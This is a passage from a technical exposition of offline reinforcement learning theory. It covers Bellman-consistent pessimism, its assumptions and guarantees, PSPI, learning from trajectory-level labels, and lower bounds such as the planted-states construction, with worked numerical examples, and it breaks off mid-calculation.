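The inputs are a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, a finite function class $F$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$. Every episode starts in the same state $s_0$.

1. For each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, compute the corrected loss $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi)$ of every $f$ in $F$. This is the estimate of the mean squared Bellman error that uses a second regression to remove the variance term.
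2. Keep the functions whose corrected loss is at most $\varepsilon$. They form the version space $F_\pi$.
3. Score the policy by the lowest value of $f(s_0,\pi)$ in its version space.
4. Output the policy with the highest score.

In one line,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

The earlier PEVI example with medicines A and B shows the difference. Suppose $F$ contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of squared Bellman errors over all records to 2.5. A function can then be off by up to 0.05 at a pair with 1,000 records, which was PEVI's penalty for such a pair. The lower bounds are about 0.53 for A, 0.23 for B followed by the standard treatment, and 0 for B followed by the rare one. PEVI's figure for A was 0.50, because it subtracted the full 0.05 at both steps. No function in the version space can be off by that much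 at both steps, since its squared errors would total 5. The function that gives A its lowest value is off by about 0.035 at each step.

Functions in the version space may overestimate $Q^\pi$ at some states. Only the minimum at $s_0$ has to be a lower bound.

### The two assumptions

Both assumptions bound a mean squared error, but over different distributions. Xie and colleagues call the occupancy of any policy in $\Pi$ an admissible distribution.

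- *Realizability*: for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, $\;\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f-T^\pi f)^2\big]\le \varepsilon_F$, where $\nu$ ranges over all admissible distributions.
- *Completeness*: for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, $\;\max_{f\in F}\,\min_{f'\in F}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f'-T^\pi f)^2\big]\le \varepsilon_{F,F}$.

The realizability error $\varepsilon_F$ is zero if $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy. Otherwise, keeping it small requires $F to contain, for each policy, a function whose Bellman error is small on the state-action pairs that any candidate policy visits, including pairs missing from the data. This is because the error of a return estimate is the average Bellman error under $d^\pi$, not under $\mu$. A function could fit the data perfectly and still put the value at $s_0$ far above $J(\pi)$. If the version space contained only such functions, the policy's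 score would not be a lower bound on $J(\pi)$.

Completeness is needed only to make the corrected loss accurate. That loss is an average over recorded pairs, so it is enough to measure violations of completeness under $\mu$.

The proof also applies the realizability assumption to $\mu$, but the definition includes $\mu$ only if it is the occupancy of a candidate policy or a mixture of such occupancies. This restriction doesn't matter when $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ exactly, because $Q^\pi$ has zero Bellman error everywhere. Older analyses measured realizability under $\mu$ and assumed all-policy coverage. These two conditions together imply the assumption above, with the error multiplied by the coverage coefficient.

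For a class with $\varepsilon_F = 0$, the theorem sets the threshold at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Otherwise it adds $39\,\varepsilon_F$, so the user has to know roughly how far the class is from being realizable.

### The guarantee

The theorem compares $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, covered or not. It does so by splitting the comparator's occupancy into a part that the data cover and a remainder. For any distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs, define

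$$C(\nu,\pi) = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\nu[(f-T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-T^\pi f)^2]}.$$

With $\nu = d^\pi$, this is the refined coefficient $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$. Let $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ be the functions in $F_\pi$ with the highest and lowest values at $s_0$, let $\Delta$ be their difference, and let $(P^\pi\Delta)(s,a)$ be the average of $\Delta$ at the next state and action. Then for any constant $C \ge 1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$ is at most the sum of two errors. The on-support error is of order

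$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_{F,F})}}{1-\gamma},$$

and the off-support error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\min_{\nu:\,C(\nu,\pi)\le C}\;\sum_{s,a}\max\{d^\pi(s,a)-\nu(s,a),\,0\}\,\big[\Delta-\gamma P^\pi\Delta\big](s,a).$$

The distribution $\nu$ is a stand-in for $d^\pi$ that the data covers well. The sum runs over the state-action pairs that the comparator visits with higher probability than $\nu$ assigns them, and the term in brackets is the difference between the Bellman errors of $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.

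In the clinic, suppose the records are unlimited, with 10% at (High, half) and 90% at (Normal, full). The full-dose policy has a tenth of its occupancy at (High, full), which never occurs in the records. If $\nu$ is entirely on (Normal, full), the coefficient is at most $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$. If $F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 10, the records don't determine the value at (High, full), so $\Delta$ is 10 there and 0 on Normal days. The off-support error is then $10 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 10$, the full range of values, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The full-dose policy has a lower bound of 0, the same as a policy that never cures anyone, and the algorithm may choose either.

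Suppose $F$ contains only functions whose value at (High, full) is between 8.5 and 9.5. The class still contains every policy's Q-function, because a patient who gets the full dose is Normal from the next day on, so the true value of that pair is 9 under every policy. The off-support error falls to 1, the lower bound rises to 8.5, and the algorithm chooses the full dose. The restriction on $F$ makes up for the missing data, but relying on it is safe only if the assumed range is correct.

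The constant $C$ appears in the proof but not in the algorithm. A smaller $C$ reduces the on-support error but may increase the off-support error, and the theorem holds for whichever value gives the smallest total. By contrast, the earlier method of Liu and colleagues estimates the density of the data, and the user has to choose a cutoff that decides which pairs count as covered.

If the data cover the comparator, we can take $\nu = d^\pi$ and the off-support error disappears. For a well-specified class this leaves

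$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi\,\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound for a non-pessimistic algorithm has the same form, but uses the largest coefficient over all policies. The comparator can also be the policy that produced the data, whose coefficient is 1.

For a coefficient of 10, a million functions, a million policies, $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a target loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the formula gives a requirement of about 3 million tuples, ignoring constants. The constants in the proof multiply the bound by about 108, which raises the requirement to about 36 billion because the number of tuples grows with the square of that factor. These constants come from a chain of convenient inequalities and are probably much larger than necessary, so the theorem is better evidence about how the loss scales than about how much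 data a particular problem needs.

### The proof in three steps

Assume that $F$ is exactly realizable and complete.

1. With high probability, every version space contains the true Q-function. Since $T^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$, no function predicts the targets built from $Q^\pi$ better than $Q^\pi$ does, so its corrected loss is zero apart from sampling error. The threshold is large enough to allow for that error in all policies at once. Therefore $J(\pi) \le f_{\max}(s_0,\pi)$, and the score of $\hat\pi$ is at most $J(\hat\pi)$.
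2. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest score, its score is at least $f_{\min}(s_0,\pi)$. Combining this with the first step gives $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le f_{\max}(s_0,\pi)-f_{\min}(s_0,\pi)$. Only the comparator's version space appears on the right.
3. The identity for return estimates turns this gap into Bellman errors:

$$f_{\max}(s_0,\pi)-f_{\min}(s_0,\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f_{\max}-T^\pi f_{\max})-(f_{\min}-T^\pi f_{\min})\big].$$

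Both functions satisfy the threshold, so by completeness their mean squared Bellman errors under $\mu$ are of order $\varepsilon$. Measuring these errors under $d^\pi$ instead of $\mu$ multiplies them by at most $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$, and taking a square root gives the bound.

The threshold shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$ for a sample average. The corrected loss compares two predictors on the same data, and the errors of similar predictors mostly cancel. Without this cancellation, the final square root would leave a rate of only $n^{-1/4}$.

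### Valid lower bounds and tight lower bounds

Xie and colleagues assume completeness for every candidate policy. Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey gives a sharper version, which shows that the proof needs much less. Write $L(\pi)$ for a policy's score. The argument for bandits carries over unchanged:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-L(\pi).$$

Every candidate's lower bound must therefore be valid, since any candidate could turn out to be $\hat\pi$, but only the comparator's must be tight.

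| Assumption | Policies that must satisfy it | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ | Every candidate | Valid lower bounds |
| Bellman completeness | The comparator | A tight lower bound |
| Data coverage | The comparator | A tight lower bound |

Under these conditions, Jiang and Xie prove the same bound as for a covered comparator. This proof involves only $f_{\min}$, and the coverage coefficient can be $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$, which lets positive and negative errors cancel.

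Completeness doesn't affect validity because the first step of the proof uses only $T^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, it contains the best predictor of the targets built from $Q^\pi$, even if it lacks the best predictors for other functions' targets. An incomplete class makes the corrected loss of those other functions too small, so the version space keeps too many of them, but the extra functions can only lower the minimum.

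The Well and Ill example illustrates this, with the same unlimited records, a tenth of them from Well. Its policy, which we call the treatment, has Q-function $q$ and a true return of 0.45. Let $z$ be the function that is 0 everywhere, whose backup $T^\pi z$ is 1 at Well and 0 elsewhere. The wrong function $g$ from that example gives an estimated return of 0.9. Suppose the only alternative to the treatment has a lower bound equal to its true return.

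| Function class | Lower bound for the treatment | Choice if the alternative is worth 0.6 | Choice if the alternative is worth 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\{q, z\}$ | 0 (valid, loose) | Alternative | Alternative, losing 0.15 |
| $\{q, z, T^\pi z\}$ | 0.45 (valid, tight) | Alternative | Treatment |
| $\{g\}$ | 0.9 (invalid) | Treatment, losing 0.15 | Treatment |

With the class $\{q,z\}$, $z$ has a squared Bellman error of 0.1, but its corrected loss is 0 because neither function predicts $z$'s targets better than $z$ does. The resulting lower bound is too low, which is harmless when the better policy is the alternative but leads to a shortfall of 0.15 when it is the treatment. With $\{g\}$, the true Q-function is missing, and the treatment is chosen over a better alternative whose bound is exact. An error in the function class for one policy can therefore invalidate the guarantee against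 another.

All-policy realizability remains a strong requirement. If $\Pi$ contains a million policies with different Q-functions, $F$ must contain all million Q-functions, including those of policies nobody would want to use. Including them loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on $|F|$ only through $\log|F|$. But it is hard to know whether a given class contains them all.

### Comparison with pointwise penalties in linear classes

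For linear functions of $d$ features, Xie and colleagues take $\Pi$ to be softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\phi(s,a)^\top\theta)$. If the class is realizable and complete, the loss against any such policy is of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\sqrt{\phi^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi}\Big],$$

up to logarithms, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ in the data. PEVI's bound contains the same expectation, but with $d/\sqrt n$ in place of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The improvement is a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the error and $d$ in the sample size, so with 100 features the algorithm needs about a hundredth of the data. It also doesn't need a linear MDP.

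PEVI's extra factor comes from its penalty matrix, which has about $d^2$ entries. In Bellman-consistent pessimism, the targets depend only on a linear function and a softmax policy, each with $d$ parameters.

The paper originally used greedy policies and made a mistake in this part of the proof. According to a footnote in the corrected version, fixing the proof for greedy policies would have added a dependence on the number of actions $|A|$. The correction instead uses softmax policies and bounds the size of that class with a result from Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The paper still claims that the factor of $d$ holds for finite, small action sets, but the number of actions enters the corrected bound only through the permitted length of $\theta$, which appears inside a logarithm.

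With the correction, the theorem compares $\hat\pi$ with a nearly optimal softmax policy, because an optimal policy need not be softmax. The data must cover this softmax policy, whereas PEVI's theorem requires coverage of the optimal policy itself.

Bellman-consistent pessimism also works in the earlier example with states U and V, where PEVI's penalties are not a valid quantifier. Bellman-consistent pessimism never subtracts a penalty, so it backs up only linear functions, for which the class is complete. Since U and V have the same feature, all 10,000 trajectories help determine the value at V, although only 100 start there.

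PEVI also does not cover a low-rank decision process whose features are unknown but belong to a known collection. The union of the corresponding linear classes is complete, so the version-space guarantee applies. But the union is not a linear class, and Jiang and Xie note that PEVI's penalty formula has no counterpart in that case.

### PSPI, a tractable version

The algorithm above compares every policy in $\Pi$, which is infeasible for large classes. Xie and colleagues therefore also proposed pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which improves one policy step by step. It starts from the policy $\pi_1$ that chooses actions uniformly at random. Round $t$ has two parts:

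1. Find the function $f_t$ in $F$ that minimises $f(s_0,\pi_t)+\lambda\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi_t)$.
2. Set $\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_t(s,a)}$.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random before each episode and follows it throughout. The minimisation is a convex quadratic problem for linear classes but is much harder with neural networks.

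For each round, the loss against a comparator $\pi$ splits into the same three terms as in PEVI's proof, here in discounted form:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_t)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f_t(s,\pi)-f_t(s,\pi_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[T^{\pi_t}f_t-f_t\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_t}}\big[f_t-T^{\pi_t}f_t\big]\Big).$$

Pessimism again keeps the last term near or below zero, and coverage of the comparator controls the middle one. The first term would be zero or negative if $\pi_t$ were greedy for $f_t$, but the algorithm must choose $\pi_t$ before computing $f_t$. The exponential update is a standard method for repeated decisions of this kind, and in every state its average shortfall against any fixed choice is at most of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$.

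The assumptions are stronger than those of the sharper version-space theorem. The middle term contains $T^{\pi_t}$, so a tight estimate requires completeness for each $\pi_t$, not just the comparator. Since these policies depend on the data, the theorem assumes realizability and completeness for every policy the updates could produce from functions in $F$. The data still need to cover only the comparator's occupancy, but the ratio of Bellman errors must be bounded under the Bellman operator of each of those policies. A bounded density ratio $C_\pi$ guarantees this.

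PSPI also learns more slowly, for two reasons. First, its multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed. $f_t$ can exceed the true value by up to $\lambda\varepsilon$, and its squared Bellman error can be about $V_{\max}/\lambda$, so the best $\lambda$ gives an error proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Second, the policy in round $T$ depends on all the earlier functions, so the number of possible policies grows like $|F|^T$ and its logarithm like $T\log|F|$. The statistical error is then of order $(T/n)^{1/3}$ and the optimisation error of order $T^{-1/2}$. They balance at $T = n^{2/5}$, which gives a rate of $n^{-1/5}$.

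In linear classes, a sum of functions in $F$ is still linear, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with $T$ and the rate improves to $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the loss takes 4 times as much data at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, 8 times at $n^{-1/3}$ and 32 times at $n^{-1/5}$.

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improves on these rates, reaching $n^{-1/2}$ for general function classes. It replaces the squared Bellman error with weighted averages of the unsquared error, which requires a second class containing candidate weights. The paper also proves that ATAC, a 2022 method derived from PSPI, does not reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate on some problems.

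PSPI has no separate policy class, because its policies are built from functions in $F$. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) extends the analysis of PSPI to large and continuous action sets by replacing $\log|A|$ with the divergence between the comparator and the starting policy. It also covers policies with their own parameters, such as a separate neural network. Changing a shared parameter can then improve the policy in one state and worsen it in another, and the right trade-off depends on how often the comparator visits each state.

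Coverage does not solve this problem. Suppose the data contain two states equally often, while the comparator spends 90% of its time in the first. If the learned policy falls short by 1 in the first state and does better by 1 in the second, its average shortfall is 0 on the data but 0.8 for the comparator, even though the density ratio is at most 1.8. Coverage works for Bellman errors because they are squared and so cannot cancel. Li and colleagues prove that a broad family of updates based on the data distribution can have a constant average shortfall even with unlimited data and exact Q-functions. They recover guarantees by adding a condition that links the policy's parameters to the value functions.

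### When only whole-trajectory returns are observed

All the results so far assume that the dataset records a reward after every action. Many datasets record only an outcome, such as a final score or whether a patient recovered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, extend PSPI's approach to $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, where each trajectory has a single label whose mean is its total reward. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 but is hidden from the learner.

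The OPAC algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together in every round. The pair must give a low value to the current policy relative to the recorded actions, have a small Bellman error, and predict the trajectory labels well. This adds the assumption that a known class of reward functions contains the true one, and it strengthens completeness, which must now hold with every candidate reward in place of the true reward. Since each candidate gives a different Bellman operator, $F$ must contain the backup of each of its functions under every one of these operators, at least approximately on the data.

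If these conditions hold exactly and OPAC runs for at least $n$ rounds, the loss against the best policy in the class is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

up to logarithms, where $C$ is the largest density ratio at any step. This means about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories for a loss of $\varepsilon$. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve the dependence on $H$ or $\varepsilon$. When the dataset includes every reward, the known lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so Ren and Xie put the price of the missing rewards at one factor of $H$, which is fifty times as many trajectories for a fifty-step problem.

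The lower bound uses a problem with one state per step, two actions, deterministic transitions and a density ratio of at most 2, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labels. A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Suppose the better action adds $\Delta$ to the reward at each step, so that always choosing the worse action loses $H\Delta$. A label between 0 and $H$ can have noise of order $H$, so detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $H^2/\Delta^2$ trajectories. Setting $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$ gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

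The dataset can contain comparisons instead of scores. If it records only which of two trajectories a person preferred, and the preferences follow a standard logistic model, the bound depends on $H$ and $C$ in the same way, up to constants that describe how informative the comparisons are.

The objective matters more than the form of the label. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the goal is to maximise the probability of success, any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, again with deterministic transitions and a density ratio of at most 2. For example, suppose the dataset records random attempts to open a combination lock with $H$ binary digits. Coverage is excellent because 0 and 1 each appear in about half of the data at every step. But only about one trajectory in $2^H$ opens the lock, or one in a billion for thirty digits,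 so nearly all the labels are 0. If the dataset also recorded whether each digit was right, a single trajectory would reveal the combination.

Polynomial guarantees are still possible for some nonlinear objectives. They require an aggregation rule that works with a Bellman-style recursion and moderate values for two further coefficients. One coefficient measures how well differences between reward functions show up in the trajectory labels, and the other measures how well they show up in the one-step regression targets.

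## Why is offline learning hard even with a correct function class?

Foster and colleagues settled Chen and Jiang's conjecture in 2021 by proving that all-policy realizability and coverage of every policy are not enough for sample-efficient offline learning. Their theorem is a lower bound on the amount of data needed. They construct a family of problems and show that any algorithm, pessimistic or not, does badly on at least one of them unless it has a very large number of samples. Earlier lower bounds, from 2020, apply to linear functions and assume a weaker kind of coverage.

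### Good coverage of the features

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of dimension $d$ and length at most 1. They also assume that the data are spread evenly over the feature directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance $\Sigma_\mu$ is $1/d$, the largest value possible. Ordinary least squares would then need only polynomially many samples for a one-step problem, but for a problem with $H$ steps, every algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's return within a constant error with probability 0.9.

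The proof uses a small decision process in which each step has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one extra state, the hub. Action 1 leads from any state to the next step's hub, while action 2 leads from an ordinary state to its own copy at the next step. Each action in each ordinary state has its own feature coordinate. The hub's feature vector has the entry $1/\sqrt m$ in each of the $m$ coordinates for action 1, so it also has length 1. By linearity, the hub's value is $\sqrt m$ times the average value of action 1 in the ordinary states. The data contain every ordinary state but no hubs.

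At the last step, ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with mean $r_0$, so the last hub is worth $\sqrt m\,r_0$. One step earlier, action 1 leads to that hub, so taking it in any ordinary state is worth $\sqrt m\,r_0$, and the hub at that step is worth $m\,r_0$. (The hubs also give small rewards, chosen to produce these values.) The value grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each earlier step, so the first hub is worth $m^{H/2}r_0$. This is 0 if $r_0 = 0$ and 1 if $r_0 = m^{-H/2}$. The data provide evidence about $r_0$ only through the last-step rewards, where +1 and −1 are almost equally likely, and telling the two cases apart takes about $1/r_0^2 = m^H$ of these rewards. For example, with 20 features and ten steps, the mean is one in 100,000 and about ten billion samples are needed.

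The class of linear functions is realizable here but not complete. Both the hub and action 1 in an ordinary state lead to the next hub. If a linear function gives the next hub the value $v$, its Bellman backup is $v$ for action 1 in every ordinary state, and $v$ plus the hub's reward at the current hub. A linear function that equals $v$ for action 1 in every ordinary state must equal $\sqrt m\,v$ at the current hub, so it can match the backup for only one value of $v$. The Bellman errors are therefore not linear in the features, so the small coverage coefficients for linear classes do not help here.

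Wang and colleagues also extend the result from evaluating policies to choosing them. They add a first decision between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, so choosing correctly requires determining whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

However, the process in the illustration has only 110 states, and simple counting would solve it if the data included the hubs. The density ratio $C_\pi$ is infinite for any policy that starts at a hub, so Foster and colleagues read the result as a warning about measuring coverage by eigenvalues.

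### Two states and unlimited data

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) reduces the problem to two states, one feature and no decisions. State A transitions to state B with reward 0. State B transitions to itself with an unknown reward $r$ at every step. The data contain only the tuple (A, 0, B), repeated any number of times. The feature is $\gamma$ at A and 1 at B.

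The true value is $r/(1-\gamma)$ at B and $\gamma$ times that at A, so it is exactly linear in the feature, with coefficient $\theta = r/(1-\gamma)$. The feature covariance is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$, close to its maximum of 1. Both of Wang and colleagues' assumptions therefore hold, but the data contain no information about $r$. If $r$ can range from 0 to 1, the value at A can range from 0 to 9.

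The Bellman equation for the recorded tuple is

$$\gamma\theta = 0 + \gamma\cdot\theta,$$

which is true for every $\theta$. LSTDQ fails for the same reason, since its matrix $A$ is $\gamma(\gamma - \gamma\cdot 1) = 0$. In a regression problem, one observation at a point with a nonzero feature would determine $\theta$. Here the observation concerns the feature at A minus $\gamma$ times the feature at B, and that difference is zero.

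The same problem arises when choosing actions. Suppose A has a second action that leads to a state C with its own unknown reward $r'$, and each action has a separate feature. The data cover both actions at A equally, and every policy has the same Q-function, which is linear. But the two actions can still have any values between 0 and 9, independently of each other, so no algorithm can reliably choose the better one.

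Enough data would reveal the answer in the finite-horizon construction, but no amount will here. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether the two results reflect the same difficulty. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) connects them with a lower bound on sample size in the discounted setting. The bound is at least exponential and can become infinite, depending on how large the smallest eigenvalue is required to be.

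*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a more recent result of this type for imitation learning, where the data come from an expert. It considers algorithms that compute their policy from a combination of candidate value functions. In its example, the class contains the expert's Q-function, but every candidate gives the two starting actions the same value, so these algorithms must choose evenly between them. None can guarantee an error below 1/4, even with infinite offline data. The theorem covers only these algorithms, unlike the bounds that apply to all algorithms.

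### The best dataset one could choose in advance

In both linear examples, the data omit a state that matters, and a better dataset would include it. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets an oracle choose which state-action pairs to record. The oracle knows the family of problems but not which member it faces, and it must choose all the pairs before seeing any results. For each chosen pair, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had unlimited data there.

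Even so, some problems with $d$ features require at least

$$\gamma\sqrt d\,\left(\frac{1}{4\sqrt2\,(1-\gamma)}\right)^{(d-1)/2}$$

recorded pairs. Zanette summarises this as roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$, although the exponent in the explicit formula is about half as large. As an illustration, 21 features give a bound of about 1,200 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is hardly prohibitive, and more than ten trillion at $\gamma = 0.99$.

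In the version about finding a good policy, the learner first chooses between a safe action worth 1/2 and a continuum of risky ones. Each risky action is a vector $a$ of length at most 1 with no negative entries. A hidden vector $w$ has length exactly 1 and also has no negative entries. A risky action has probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma,\,1)$ of leading to a second state, which offers the same risky actions. Otherwise the episode ends. The reward is either $\max(a^\top w - \gamma,\,0)$ or always zero, and the learner does not know which.

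If the rewards exist, the best risky action is $w$, with a value of 1. The value of any other risky action $a$ is exactly $a^\top w$, which is linear in $a$. When $a^\top w$ is below $\gamma$, the reward is zero and the value comes entirely from the chance of reaching the second state. Above $\gamma$, that chance is 1 and the reward makes up the difference. If the rewards don't exist, every risky action is worth 0. The rewards in the two cases differ only for actions within a small cap around $w$, where $a^\top w$ exceeds $\gamma$. The number of separate caps grows exponentially with $d$, so a dataset of moderate size must miss some of them. If it misses the one around $w$, the learner cannot determine whether the safe action is better, and the wrong choice reduces the value by at least 1/2.

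An online algorithm solves the same problem with $d+1$ queries. It works out $w$ from the transition probabilities of $d$ well-chosen actions, then tries $w$ once to find out whether it yields a reward. An offline learner can often work out $w$ from the same probabilities, but it cannot then try $w$.

Foster and colleagues point out a limit on the oracle that matters for pessimism. No data distribution has bounded density ratios for all policies in Zanette's family, so poor coverage could still explain the hardness. The linear results also use processes whose transitions are deterministic or can be made so, and such processes cannot settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture. With deterministic transitions, the variance term that causes the double-sampling problem is zero, so minimising the Bellman error works under realizability and bounded density ratios.

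### Planted and unplanted states

Foster and colleagues needed random transitions and many states. Their process has one real decision, made at the start: action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward, and action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the intermediate states. They call the states in this subset planted and the other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, unplanted.

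A planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. Once the process enters W, X, Y or Z, it stays there forever. The reward per step is 1 in X, 0 in Y, $\alpha/\beta$ in Z and $3\gamma/8$ in W. The reward in Z offsets any difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so every intermediate state has value $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, whether planted or not.

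The problem belongs to one of two families, and each family includes every possible choice of planted subset of the stated size.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\alpha$, chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$, chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3.04 | 3.04 |
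| Value of action 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.03 | 4.05 |

Action 1 is better in family 1, and action 2 is better in family 2. The actions differ only at the start, so within each family every policy has the same Q-function, regardless of which subset is planted. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the Q-functions for families 1 and 2. The two-function class $F = \{f_1, f_2\}$ therefore satisfies all-policy realizability.

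One eighth of the data come from the start, half come evenly from all the intermediate states, and three eighths evenly from W, X and Y. Both actions are equally common. Each state-action pair at the start, W, X and Y therefore has probability 1/16 in the data. A policy that takes action 2 reaches each planted state with probability at most 4 divided by the number of intermediate states, which is at most 16 times the probability of the corresponding pair in the data. The density ratio is therefore at most 16 for every policy at every step.

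The constants make the overall frequencies of X, Y and Z the same in both families, so these frequencies can't be used to tell the families apart. A record from a random intermediate state leads to X with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$ in family 1 and $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac18$ in family 2. In both families, the probability of Y is 1/2 and that of Z is 3/8. The reward at Z would identify the family, but it is never recorded because Z appears in the data only as a next state.

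The learner could estimate $\alpha$ directly if it knew which states were planted. Records of action 2 at the start identify some planted states, but each such state is useful only if another record begins there. With $n$ records and $S$ states, a rough count gives $n^2/(32S)$ such pairs of records, so they are rare until $n$ is of order $\sqrt S$. The theorem's bound is somewhat lower. Any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples loses an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the two families.

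For the patient described by 100 yes-or-no measurements, $S$ is about $10^{30}$. The constants in the proof imply that with half a billion records and $\gamma = 0.9$, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 0.25, out of a possible 1.01, on some problem. The number of records a sample-efficient algorithm needs would not depend on $S$, because the density ratio is 16 and $\log|F|$ is $\log 2$.

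The construction doesn't need a long horizon either, since it works with three steps without the repeated final states. It is also a linear problem with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, so a small feature dimension does not help. An online learner could try action 2 repeatedly and average the results, and the number of trials it would need doesn't depend on $S$.

### Over-coverage

The difficulty comes from data that no policy could produce. If the records of intermediate states came only from planted states, a share $\alpha$ of them would lead to X, and a few dozen would usually be enough to show whether $\alpha$ is 1/4 or 1/2. With records from unplanted states mixed in, the learner can't identify which records to ignore. Foster and colleagues call the inclusion of such data strong over-coverage. Xie and Jiang had previously noticed that it could mislead certain algorithms.

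A bounded density ratio permits over-coverage, because it places no condition on state-action pairs that no policy visits. This is harmless when there are few states, since the learner can estimate each one separately. In large problems, the learner has to pool records from different states, and it has only the function class to guide it on which states are alike. Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both constant over the intermediate states, so a learner guided by them would pool states whose transitions differ.

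Completeness would provide the missing information. In family 2, the backup of $f_1$ is $\gamma/2$ at planted states and $\gamma/6$ at unplanted ones, in units of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A complete class must contain such a function for every possible planted subset. If a quarter of the intermediate states are planted, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible subsets is about 0.81 times the number of intermediate states. A bound that depends on $\log|F|$ would then grow linearly in $S$, which is worse than waiting for states to repeat.

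### What pessimism does on this problem

This example tests whether the version-space algorithm can rule out $f_1$ when $F = \{f_1, f_2\}$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the algorithm has unlimited data from family 2. The true Q-function is $f_2$, and its corrected loss is zero.

At the start and at W, X and Y, $f_1$ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. At the intermediate states it predicts 2.25, while its backup is 4.5 at planted states and 1.5 at unplanted ones. The mean squared Bellman error is therefore

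$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac14(2.25-4.5)^2+\tfrac34(2.25-1.5)^2\Big)\approx 0.84,$$

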